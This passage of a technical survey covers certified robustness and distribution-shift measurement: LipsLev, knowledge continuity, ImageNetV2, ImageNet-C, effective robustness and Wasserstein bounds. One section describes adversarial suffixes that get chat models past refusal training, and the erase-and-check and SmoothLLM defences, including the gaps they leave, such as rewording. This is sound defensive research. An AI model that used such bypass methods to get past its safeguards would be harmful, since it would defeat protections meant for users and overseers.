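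Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one-layer networks whose layers they divided by these bounds, so that G is at most 1. The table gives percentages for one type of model per data set, averaged over three training runs. The exhaustive check tries every single edit, so it gives the exact robust accuracy. An exhaustive check for two edits would take too long, so the last column gives accuracy under an attack instead.

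| Data | Accuracy | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles, because the exhaustive check took about 16 minutes for each. LipsLev took 0.014 seconds.

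The certified figures never exceed the exhaustive ones, so the published results show no sign of false certificates at one edit. But the proof does not support the certified figures as published. In a larger test on 1,000 Fake-News articles, one type of model had a certified accuracy of 88.9 percent at one edit and 4.3 percent at ten. Its filter is 10 characters wide, so the crude correction would reduce the figure for one edit to 4.3 percent.

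The constraint also makes the classifiers less accurate. On SST-2, an ordinarily trained network of the same design reached up to 89 percent accuracy, though LipsLev could certify none of its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 56 percent. Adding layers lowered both accuracy and certified accuracy.

Randomized smoothing can also produce certificates measured in edits if it deletes random characters instead of adding noise. In the paper's comparison, a method of this kind certified somewhat more of SST-2 at one edit (21 to 22 percent) but less than 5 percent of AG-News.

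Extending LipsLev to transformers would require a bound for attention and another for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because changing one character can alter how a word is split. Transformers that read single characters don't need such a tokenizer, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that these models do badly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews.

### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid measuring distances between texts. They compare how much the loss differs between two examples with how far apart the network places them in one of its hidden layers. A network is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average of

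|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / (distance between the hidden outputs for x and x′)

over random pairs of examples is below ε. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this is an average of ratios, not a maximum.

A small ε limits how often examples with similar hidden outputs have very different losses. If two examples are less than δ apart in the hidden layer and their losses differ by more than η, the ratio of loss difference to distance exceeds η/δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing such a pair is at most εδ/η. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, it is at most 5 percent.

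The paper's main theorem is a stronger claim about examples within δ of a chosen reference set. When that set is very rare in the data, its bound on the probability of a large change in loss is also about εδ/η. This cannot hold in general, because an average can be small even when a few examples are fragile. Suppose one example in a thousand belongs to a tight cluster, in which half the examples have a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1. All other examples have a loss of 0 and are at least 1 away from the cluster. Then ε is only about 0.001, but half the examples near any member of the cluster have the opposite loss.

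Knowledge continuity therefore gives no guarantee for a particular text, and an attacker can choose texts that are rare in the data. It also doesn't limit how far one edit moves the hidden output. It has been more useful as a diagnostic and a training penalty, though the evidence for both uses comes from attacks rather than certificates. Across a range of language models, average volatility (the paper's name for the ratio above) explained 35 percent of the variation in how often a word-substitution attack succeeded. Penalising volatility in training raised the accuracy of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) on IMDB under that attack from 63.9 to 87.8 percent.

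### Erase-and-check

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get an answer by adding a string of tokens to the request. The added string can be longer than the request and look like nonsense, so a certificate for small, unnoticeable changes wouldn't cover it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens prompts before the model answers.

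The erase-and-check procedure can use any classifier that labels a prompt safe or harmful. It runs the classifier on the prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the classifier labels any version harmful. To cover added endings of up to 20 tokens, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, which makes 21 versions including the full prompt. If an attacker has added 13 tokens, the version with the last 13 erased is the request before the attack.

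If the classifier labels a request P harmful, erase-and-check is guaranteed to reject P followed by any ending of up to 20 tokens. The certified detection rate therefore equals the share of unaltered harmful requests that the classifier catches, and can be measured without running an attack. The language model Llama 2 caught 92 percent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, caught all 120 test requests. Llama 2's answers are partly random, so its guarantee concerns the probability of detection.

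A classifier that labels everything harmful would have a perfect certified detection rate, so the false-alarm rate matters as much. For endings of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check wrongly rejected about 3 percent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2 percent with DistilBERT. The safe prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, so erasing 20 tokens usually removed the whole prompt. Longer prompts would give the classifier more fragments to classify, which could raise the false-alarm rate.

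The number of versions grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For up to two insertions in a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, the procedure has to check

1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051

versions: the prompt itself, every version with one token erased and every version with two erased. Allowing three insertions raises this to 166,751. With DistilBERT and much shorter prompts, checking took 0.3 seconds per prompt for two insertions and 28 seconds for six. Inserting a single unbroken string is easier to cover. For a string of up to 20 tokens in the same 100-token prompt, 1,811 versions are enough.

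Erase-and-check certifies longer additions than a majority vote over the same versions could, because it needs only one version to be labeled harmful. Kumar and colleagues proved that a vote can certify additions of at most half the number of erased tokens, since the altered versions can outnumber the ones that reveal the request. Erase-and-check does not guarantee that a safe prompt will still be labeled safe after an attack, but an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful.

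The guarantee doesn't cover rewording because the proof relies on recovering the original request, P, by erasing tokens. If the attacker replaces a word or rephrases the request, no erased version equals P. The procedure may still reject the new prompt, but only if the classifier flags the new wording or some fragment of it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. The certificate also doesn't cover what the language model writes in reply to a prompt that passes the filter.

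### Certificates for large language models since 2025

Most of this newer work also certifies a procedure built around the language model, so the model can be any size. Newhouse and colleagues, by contrast, computed bounds from the weights of models with 145 million parameters.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its formal certificate. If each of N copies independently defeats the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

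P(at least N/2 of the N copies defeat the attack).

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this probability is 99.4 percent. α is calculated on the assumption that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added ending change. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who finds an ending that still works after that many changes.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In experiments with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some k. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters change, and derives a new bound on the defence's success. But k and ε come from measurements on known attacks, so the bound is closer to a forecast than to a worst-case proof.

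*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) builds a smoothing certificate by removing random parts of the prompt, since adding Gaussian noise to words has no clear meaning. It also accounts for the fixed instructions and formatting around a user's message, which a chat model needs intact.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text against a different threat, an attacker who alters part of the training data. It builds on certificates for classifiers that combine the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data, so that each altered example can affect only one vote. Text generation is harder to certify than classification because each token influences all later ones and many continuations are acceptable. The paper therefore certifies that an attacker cannot force a particular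 harmful output, even if some tokens change. Its certificates cover single tokens, phrases and multi-turn conversations.

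## ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C: accuracy lost under distribution shift

The certificates described so far do not cover photographs from a new source. Researchers usually measure the effect of such a shift by comparing a network's accuracy on two labelled collections. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that networks lose accuracy even when the second collection closely imitates the first.

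### A new test set made the old way

ImageNet's creators collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr and paid online workers to select the ones that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with Flickr photographs from a similar period to build ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images. They also made a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10 from the same source as the original CIFAR-10 images. Every model they tested did worse on the new images. The table gives some of the results in percent.

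| Model | Data | Original test set | New test set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits each set of results well. For ImageNet it is

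new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

and for CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69. Since both slopes are above 1, more accurate models lose less.

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one percentage point. Overfitting to the old test sets was a more plausible explanation, since researchers had used them for almost ten years to choose between designs and could have favoured models that happened to suit those images. Later models should then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have caused a similar loss in all models, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

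To test this, they built three versions of ImageNetV2 that differ in how often workers had selected each image for its class. The version in the table has an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original test set's 0.71, and models lost 11.8 points on it on average. They lost only 3.2 points on a version with an average frequency of 0.85, and gained 2.1 points on the most frequently selected images (0.93). All three versions contain correctly labelled images, so a detail of the selection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy still fell when the frequencies matched, possibly because each frequency comes from only about ten workers, so some images may be harder than their frequencies suggest. The added difficulty seems not to affect people much. In a small CIFAR-10 test using the images that were hardest for models, people did about equally well on old and new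 ones.

A simple model of difficulty also produces straight lines. Suppose that a network with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), and that difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of the accuracy (Φ⁻¹, as in randomized smoothing) is therefore a linear function of skill on every test set, so the probits on any two test sets are linearly related. If every old image has difficulty 0 and every new one 0.5, the accuracy of a network with skill 1 falls from 84 to 69 percent, while that of one with skill 2 falls only from 98 to 93 percent. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

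### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's existing test images at five levels of severity. This avoids the work of collecting new photographs. It also means the changes to each image are known, whereas nobody can say exactly how new photographs differ from the old ones. The two researchers ask others not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks cope with corruptions they haven't seen.

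Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. For each corruption, the corruption error is

(sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of a network's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions, in percent. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. Suppose fog raises a network's error rate from 20 to 60 percent and AlexNet's from 40 to 75 percent. The network's corruption error is 60/75 = 80 percent, but its relative corruption error is 40/35 = 114 percent, because fog raised its error rate by 40 points and AlexNet's by 35.

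ImageNet-P measures how stable a network's answers are under small changes to an image. It turns each test image into sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the image slides sideways one pixel at a time or gradually tilts. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. For noise, it is the share of frames whose answer differs from the answer on the clean image. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the mean flip rate averages this over ten kinds of perturbation. Like a certificate, the flip rate does not depend on the true class.

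| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its relative mCE is slightly worse, so its advantage comes from being more accurate in general. Larger and newer designs improved on both measures. Slightly enlarging or shrinking an image still changed a ResNet-18's answer at 15.6 percent of steps. Gains on ImageNet-C do not always carry over to ImageNet-P. Adding batch normalization to VGG-19 lowered its mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but made it less stable on ImageNet-P.

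### Effective robustness

If a more accurate network also does better on shifted data, this may show only that it is more accurate. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They fit a line to the results of 78 networks with standard training, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). The line gives a baseline β, the accuracy on shifted data to expect from a standard network with a given ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a network is

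ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy).

In the study, a ResNet-50 has 76.13 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 image classes has almost the same accuracy, 76.18 percent. The formula of Recht and colleagues predicts about 64.3 percent on ImageNetV2 for both. The ResNet-50's effective robustness is −0.77 points, which puts its accuracy at roughly 63.5 percent, while the ResNet-152's is +2.09 points, or roughly 66.4 percent accuracy.

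A network with high effective robustness may still not be useful, because a training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. The study therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data from applying the method to a given network.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including corruptions, attacks, and natural shifts such as video frames, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and ImageNetV2. Most methods designed to improve robustness had little or no effect on the natural shifts. Training on much more data helped most consistently, but the gains were small. The most accurate network, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23,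 meaning it lost slightly more accuracy than predicted. Training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone does not explain the gains.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. They plotted the probits of the two accuracies against each other and used R² to measure how well a straight line fits, where 1 means a perfect fit.

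| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

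On several of these shifts, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off the line. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line.

A model with two Gaussian classes shows how such a line can arise. The class means are μ and −μ, and the standard deviation is σ in every direction. A linear classifier through the origin with a weight vector w of length 1 has accuracy Φ(w·μ/σ). Now let the shift change the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and β is now just a number, and multiply the standard deviation by γ. Then

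new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + (β/γσ) × w·Δ.

As with random noise, w·Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, which makes the last term tiny in high dimensions, so all classifiers lie close to a single line with slope α/γ.

The argument fails if the data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in every direction. Classifiers that rely on different directions then lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the noise the same covariance as the images, which raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

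The line also fails for tissue slides, where ordinary accuracy was almost no guide to accuracy at a new hospital. Models that scored 95 percent on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from a hospital absent from that data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

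### Estimating the loss without labels

Fitting the line requires labels for the shifted data, which are often unavailable. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) replaces accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, which needs no labels. The paper reports that when accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one.

To use this, one measures the agreement of many pairs of networks on both sets of inputs, fits a line to the probits, and applies that line to a network's ordinary accuracy. Suppose the fitted line is

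new probit = 0.9 × old probit − 0.3.

A network with an ordinary accuracy of 84.1 percent has a probit of 1, so its predicted probit under shift is 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72.6 percent. Without labels, one can check that agreement between networks follows a line, but not that accuracy follows the same line, because networks also agree when they make the same mistake.

### Do worst-case measures predict these losses?

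Robustness to attacks does not appear to predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among networks without standard training, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between the two, compared with 0.24 for robustness to corruptions. Recht and colleagues had already found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell almost exactly on the usual line relating accuracy on the original and new test sets. Networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained for randomized smoothing also stayed close to the usual line, with an effective robustness between 0.04 and 0.28 points. The attacks in Taori's study were small and not adapted to each network, so they measure worst-case robustness only roughly.

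Results differ for shifts that resemble small perturbations. One of the video tests takes a frame with up to 20 similar neighbours and counts a failure if the network misclassifies any of them. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training also lowered their accuracy in general. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the standard ResNet-50 on the first collection and 0.7 points lower on the second.

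Adversarial training has a clearer benefit on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart trained without the method. Adversarial training can also help with ordinary small changes to images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, reduced prediction flips by 41 percent on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

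The Gaussian model suggests why attacks and natural shifts can give such different results. A natural shift does not depend on the classifier, so w·Δ is close to zero. An attacker who knows w can choose Δ = −w, which gives w·Δ its largest possible magnitude. With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90 percent to about 81.5 percent after a random shift and to 65 percent after the attacker's shift.

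Adversarial distances measured around familiar inputs also contain no information about inputs far away. The three-neuron network has a minimum adversarial distance of 0.8 at x = 0.2. Suppose inputs from a new source lie near x = 3, and half of them belong to the positive class. The network classifies them all as negative, so it gets half of them wrong, but the distance at x = 0.2 is still 0.8.

### Distance ratios for corrupted images

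Newer networks do better on ImageNet-C, but corruption still lowers their accuracy a lot. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, 66.5 for one with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 design. ConvNeXt-base makes 37 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean images but about 54 percent as many on corrupted ones. The strongest models of 2026 may do better than ConvNeXt-base.

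The same paper uses distance ratios to study where corruption affects the network. For each channel, it computes the ratio for a clean image and its corrupted version. Yang and colleagues call this ratio a local Lipschitz constant, although a single pair gives only a lower bound. In a ResNet-18, the share of channels with a ratio below a given threshold fell from the early layers to the later ones.

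They then ranked the channels in the network's first stage by average ratio, switched off either the high-ratio or the low-ratio half, and retrained only a linear output layer on clean images. Networks that kept the low-ratio half lost less accuracy on corrupted images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed which channels the network could use. However, it tested only one small network. A low ratio also isn't enough by itself, since a channel with constant output has a ratio of zero but carries no information.

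The paper's training method keeps channels that respond similarly to clean and corrupted images and replaces the others with rearranged copies. It lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7 to 74.5 percent. The method selects channels using a similarity measure other than the distance ratio, so this improvement is not a direct test of the ratio.

The gains also carried over unevenly to real bad weather. On artificially corrupted street scenes, the method improved six segmentation networks, which label every pixel, by 3.0 to 6.3 points. On photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the same networks changed by −0.3 to +3.8 points, and four of them changed by at most 0.3. Like the results of Taori and colleagues, this suggests that progress on artificial corruptions only weakly predicts progress on natural shifts.

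### A diagnostic based on weights and activations

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, look for signs of distribution shift in the connections between neurons. They multiply each weight in a fully connected layer by the activation it receives, and count the connection as significant if the product is large compared with a threshold based on all the products entering the same neuron. For each class, they record the share of images for which each connection is significant. If this share is p for one class and q for another, the connection contributes

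p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the separation between them. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares are equal. Shares of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.37.

Average separation was much lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet in all three trained networks.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

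In a small CIFAR-10 network, separation fell from 0.282 on the original test set to 0.193 on the new test set built by Recht and colleagues. An InceptionV3 that had memorised randomly shuffled labels had a separation of 0.012 on ImageNet, close to the 0.008 of an untrained InceptionV3.

Khaitan and Banerjee present the method as a way to analyse whole models rather than to flag individual unfamiliar inputs, which is what distance-based detectors do. It covers only fully connected layers, which in these ImageNet networks means the last layer. ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, so part of the fall may come from comparing different classes. The paper also states that shifted data make the significant connections within each class less predictable, as measured by entropy. The reported entropy rose for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but fell from 0.299 to 0.265 for InceptionV3. Using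 separation as a measure of robustness would also require knowing whether networks that lose more of it lose more accuracy, and three ImageNet networks are too few to establish that.

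## Wasserstein bounds: guarantees for a whole shifted distribution

A network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 does not guarantee its accuracy on the next collection of photographs. A guarantee has to cover every distribution within some distance of the original data, which requires a measure of distance between distributions. Most work on such guarantees uses the Wasserstein distance.

### The basic guarantee

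One can turn a distribution P into another distribution Q by moving its probability mass. A transport plan states how much mass goes from each point x to each point x′. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that the mass must move:

W₁(P, Q) = the smallest average of ‖x − x′‖ over all plans that turn P into Q.

If a score f has Lipschitz constant L, mass that moves from x to x′ changes its score by at most L‖x − x′‖. Averaging over the best plan gives

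|mean of f under P − mean of f under Q| ≤ L × W₁(P, Q).

No better bound is possible from L alone, because W₁ is also the largest difference in means that any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce. This result is called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Brau and colleagues note that Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator, use 1-Lipschitz networks to measure W₁ in this way.

### A few inputs can move a long way

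Suppose all the data for the three-neuron network sit at x = 0.2, so the mean score is 0.8. For a shift of W₁ = 0.3, the global Lipschitz constant of 4 gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.4 on the mean score.

This bound is nearly tight, even though the slope around 0.2 has size 1 and no input within 0.8 of that point changes class, because W₁ limits only the average movement. Moving 0.3 percent of the mass by 100 gives a W₁ distance of exactly 0.3. The score at x = 100.2 is −393.8, so the mean falls to −0.384. The slope far from the data therefore matters even if every local certificate is good.

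If inputs cannot move so far, a tighter bound is possible. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) finds the largest rise in loss within a distance t of any data point, as a function of t, and draws the lowest concave curve on or above it. The height of this curve at the size of the shift bounds the rise in the mean loss. The same method bounds a fall in the score. If no input of the three-neuron network can exceed 3, the score can fall by at most 5.8, at a distance of 2.8. The curve then starts as a straight line with slope 5.8/2.8 = 2.07, so the mean score stays above 0.17 instead of −0.4. Without a limit on the inputs, the slope is 4 and the bound is no tighter.

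Another option is the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, which penalizes long moves more heavily. It is the square root of the average squared distance moved under the best transport plan. Moving 0.3 percent of the mass by 100 gives a W₂ of 5.5. If W₂ is at most 0.3, too little mass can reach the steep region to bring the mean score below 0.5. The limiting case, W_∞, is the largest distance that any of the mass moves under the best plan. Bounding W_∞ gives the usual adversarial setting, in which every input has the same maximum perturbation.

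### From mean score to accuracy

A bound on the mean score does not bound accuracy. In the example where the mean score is −0.384, the network still gives its original answer on 99.7 percent of the inputs.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work and treats worst-case accuracy as a problem of allocating a limited amount of movement among inputs. Causing an error on a correctly classified input uses movement equal to its minimum adversarial distance (squared for W₂), so the worst shift targets the inputs with the smallest distances first. Suppose four equally common inputs have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2, and the average movement is at most 0.2, for a total of 0.8. Changing the class of the first two inputs uses 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 is enough to change half of the third input's mass, so the error rate is 62.5 percent. If each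 input could move by at most 0.2, only the first would change class and the error rate would be 25 percent.

For the three-neuron network, with all data at 0.2 and the positive class correct, an input must move 0.8 to be misclassified. The table shows the worst cases for a shift of 0.3. The mean in the last row is a limit that shifts can approach but not reach.

| Limit on the shift | Lowest mean score | Lowest accuracy |
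|---|---|---|
| W_∞ ≤ 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% |
| W₂ ≤ 0.3 | 0.5 | 85.9% |
| W₁ ≤ 0.3 | −0.4 | 62.5% |

For real networks, the exact distances to misclassification are usually unknown. Certified radii never overestimate these distances, so using them in the calculation gives a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy for shifts of the test sample. Using distances found by attacks gives an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

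Ranking networks by their worst-case mean loss can be misleading. Suppose one network scores the correct class 0.01 above the wrong one on every input. Another scores it 0.001 below on nine inputs in ten and 10 above on the tenth. The second network has the lower cross-entropy, 0.62 against 0.69, but its accuracy is 10 percent against 100. If the scores stay constant around each input, a small shift doesn't change these figures. Le and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, ranking by worst-case mean loss can favour a network with almost no robust accuracy over one with perfect robust accuracy. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that worst-case mean loss and robust accuracy rank in opposite orders.

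### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training chooses a network's weights to minimise the mean loss under the worst distribution within a given distance. Searching over all distributions directly is infeasible. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit on distance with a penalty γ. For each example x they compute

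φ(x) = the largest value of loss(x′) − γ‖x − x′‖² over all x′.

If the average squared movement is at most ρ, the worst mean loss is at most

γρ + mean of φ(x).

This bound holds for every γ ≥ 0, and the best γ makes it exact.

In the three-neuron example, let the loss be the negative of the score, with ρ = 0.09 (a W₂ of 0.3) and γ = 5/3. The best move from 0.2 is 0.3 to the right, which raises the loss from −0.8 to −0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.15. So φ is −0.65, and adding γρ = 0.15 gives −0.5. The mean score is therefore at least 0.5, as in the table.

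Training alternates between finding the worst x′ for each example by gradient ascent and updating the weights to reduce the loss at x′. The paper's implementation takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training. If the gradient of the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant and γ is large enough compared with it, the objective for x′ has a single peak and gradient ascent finds the true maximum. ReLU networks don't meet this condition because their gradients are discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation. A large γ also protects only against small shifts. With a smaller γ, the search may miss the maximum and return a bound that is too low.

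On MNIST, all the training methods compared reached at least 99 percent accuracy on unaltered digits. Sinha and colleagues' method resisted small attacks at least as well as standard adversarial training but did worse against large ones. Even at the γ used in this experiment, the search had a single peak for only 98 percent of the training images. The guarantee for the whole population also includes a term for sampling error, which the paper's plots of the certificate omit. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use. Certifying the test sample itself avoids the term, but the guarantee then covers only shifts of that sample.

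### Attacks with a shared budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, estimate the worst-case loss from gradients. For a small W₂ shift of size δ,

worst mean loss ≈ ordinary mean loss + δ × √(mean squared gradient norm).

Their attack moves each image by an amount proportional to its gradient norm, repeats this for up to 50 steps and keeps the whole test set within the budget. They set the loss to zero for images that the network already misclassifies, so that the attack uses none of the budget on them.

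The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. AutoAttack limits the change to each image separately, while the other attacks limit W₂.

| Attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| W₂ attack, cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| W₂ attack, AutoAttack's scale-free loss | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| W₂ attack, same loss set to zero for errors | 45.46 | 61.69 |

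The W₂ limit allows everything that the separate limits allow, so the true worst-case accuracy in the lower rows cannot be higher than in the first row. Most of the attacks with unsuitable losses still gave higher accuracies than the first row, which is another example of a weak attack making networks look robust.

Bai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on accuracy from the gradient formula. Computing their bounds takes at most about 1.5 seconds per 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. But the formula is accurate only for small shifts, and at a shift of 8/255 the supposed lower bound was above the measured accuracy for some networks. For the three-neuron network, the formula is exact up to a W₂ of 0.72, because until then moving inputs into the steep region doesn't lower the mean score any further. At a W₂ of 2, the formula predicts a mean score of −1.2, but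 the worst shift moves inputs into the steep region and lowers the mean to −2.34.

In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used the attack to continue training five robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 passes through the original data. Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose for all five. One network, previously trained only on CIFAR-10, improved from 43.8 to 53.4 percent and also gained 2 points under an ordinary attack. Another, pretrained with 20 million synthetic images, improved from 52.1 to 55.9 percent but lost 1.4 points under the ordinary attack. These figures are the best of several training settings and were measured with 20-step attacks, so a stronger attack might lower them.

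Le and colleagues have since built such an attack. It first searches for nearby misclassified versions of each image, then divides the budget among them, sometimes moving only part of an image's probability mass. Under a W₂ limit, it reduced accuracy further than the earlier attack on every network they tested, and it ran faster.

### Certifying accuracy by adding noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, obtain a guarantee for accuracy without computing a network's Lipschitz constant. Like randomized smoothing, their method adds Gaussian noise to the input, but it runs the network on a single noisy copy and returns that answer. Let h(x) be the probability that the answer is right. If two inputs are a distance t apart, their clouds of noisy copies overlap, and h can differ by at most the share that doesn't overlap, which is

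ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1.

This function is concave, so its average over a transport plan is at most its value at the average distance. If W₁ is at most ε and the correct labels move with their inputs, then

accuracy on the shifted data ≥ accuracy on the original data − ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.5, the noisy three-neuron network is right 93.7 percent of the time at x = 0.2. For a W₁ shift of 0.3, ψ is 23.6 points, so the certified accuracy is 70.1 percent. The true worst case is about 75.6 percent, compared with 62.5 percent without noise. The noise therefore lowers accuracy by 6.3 points on the original data but improves the worst case. The steep region has no effect, because an input that moves far can still cause only one error.

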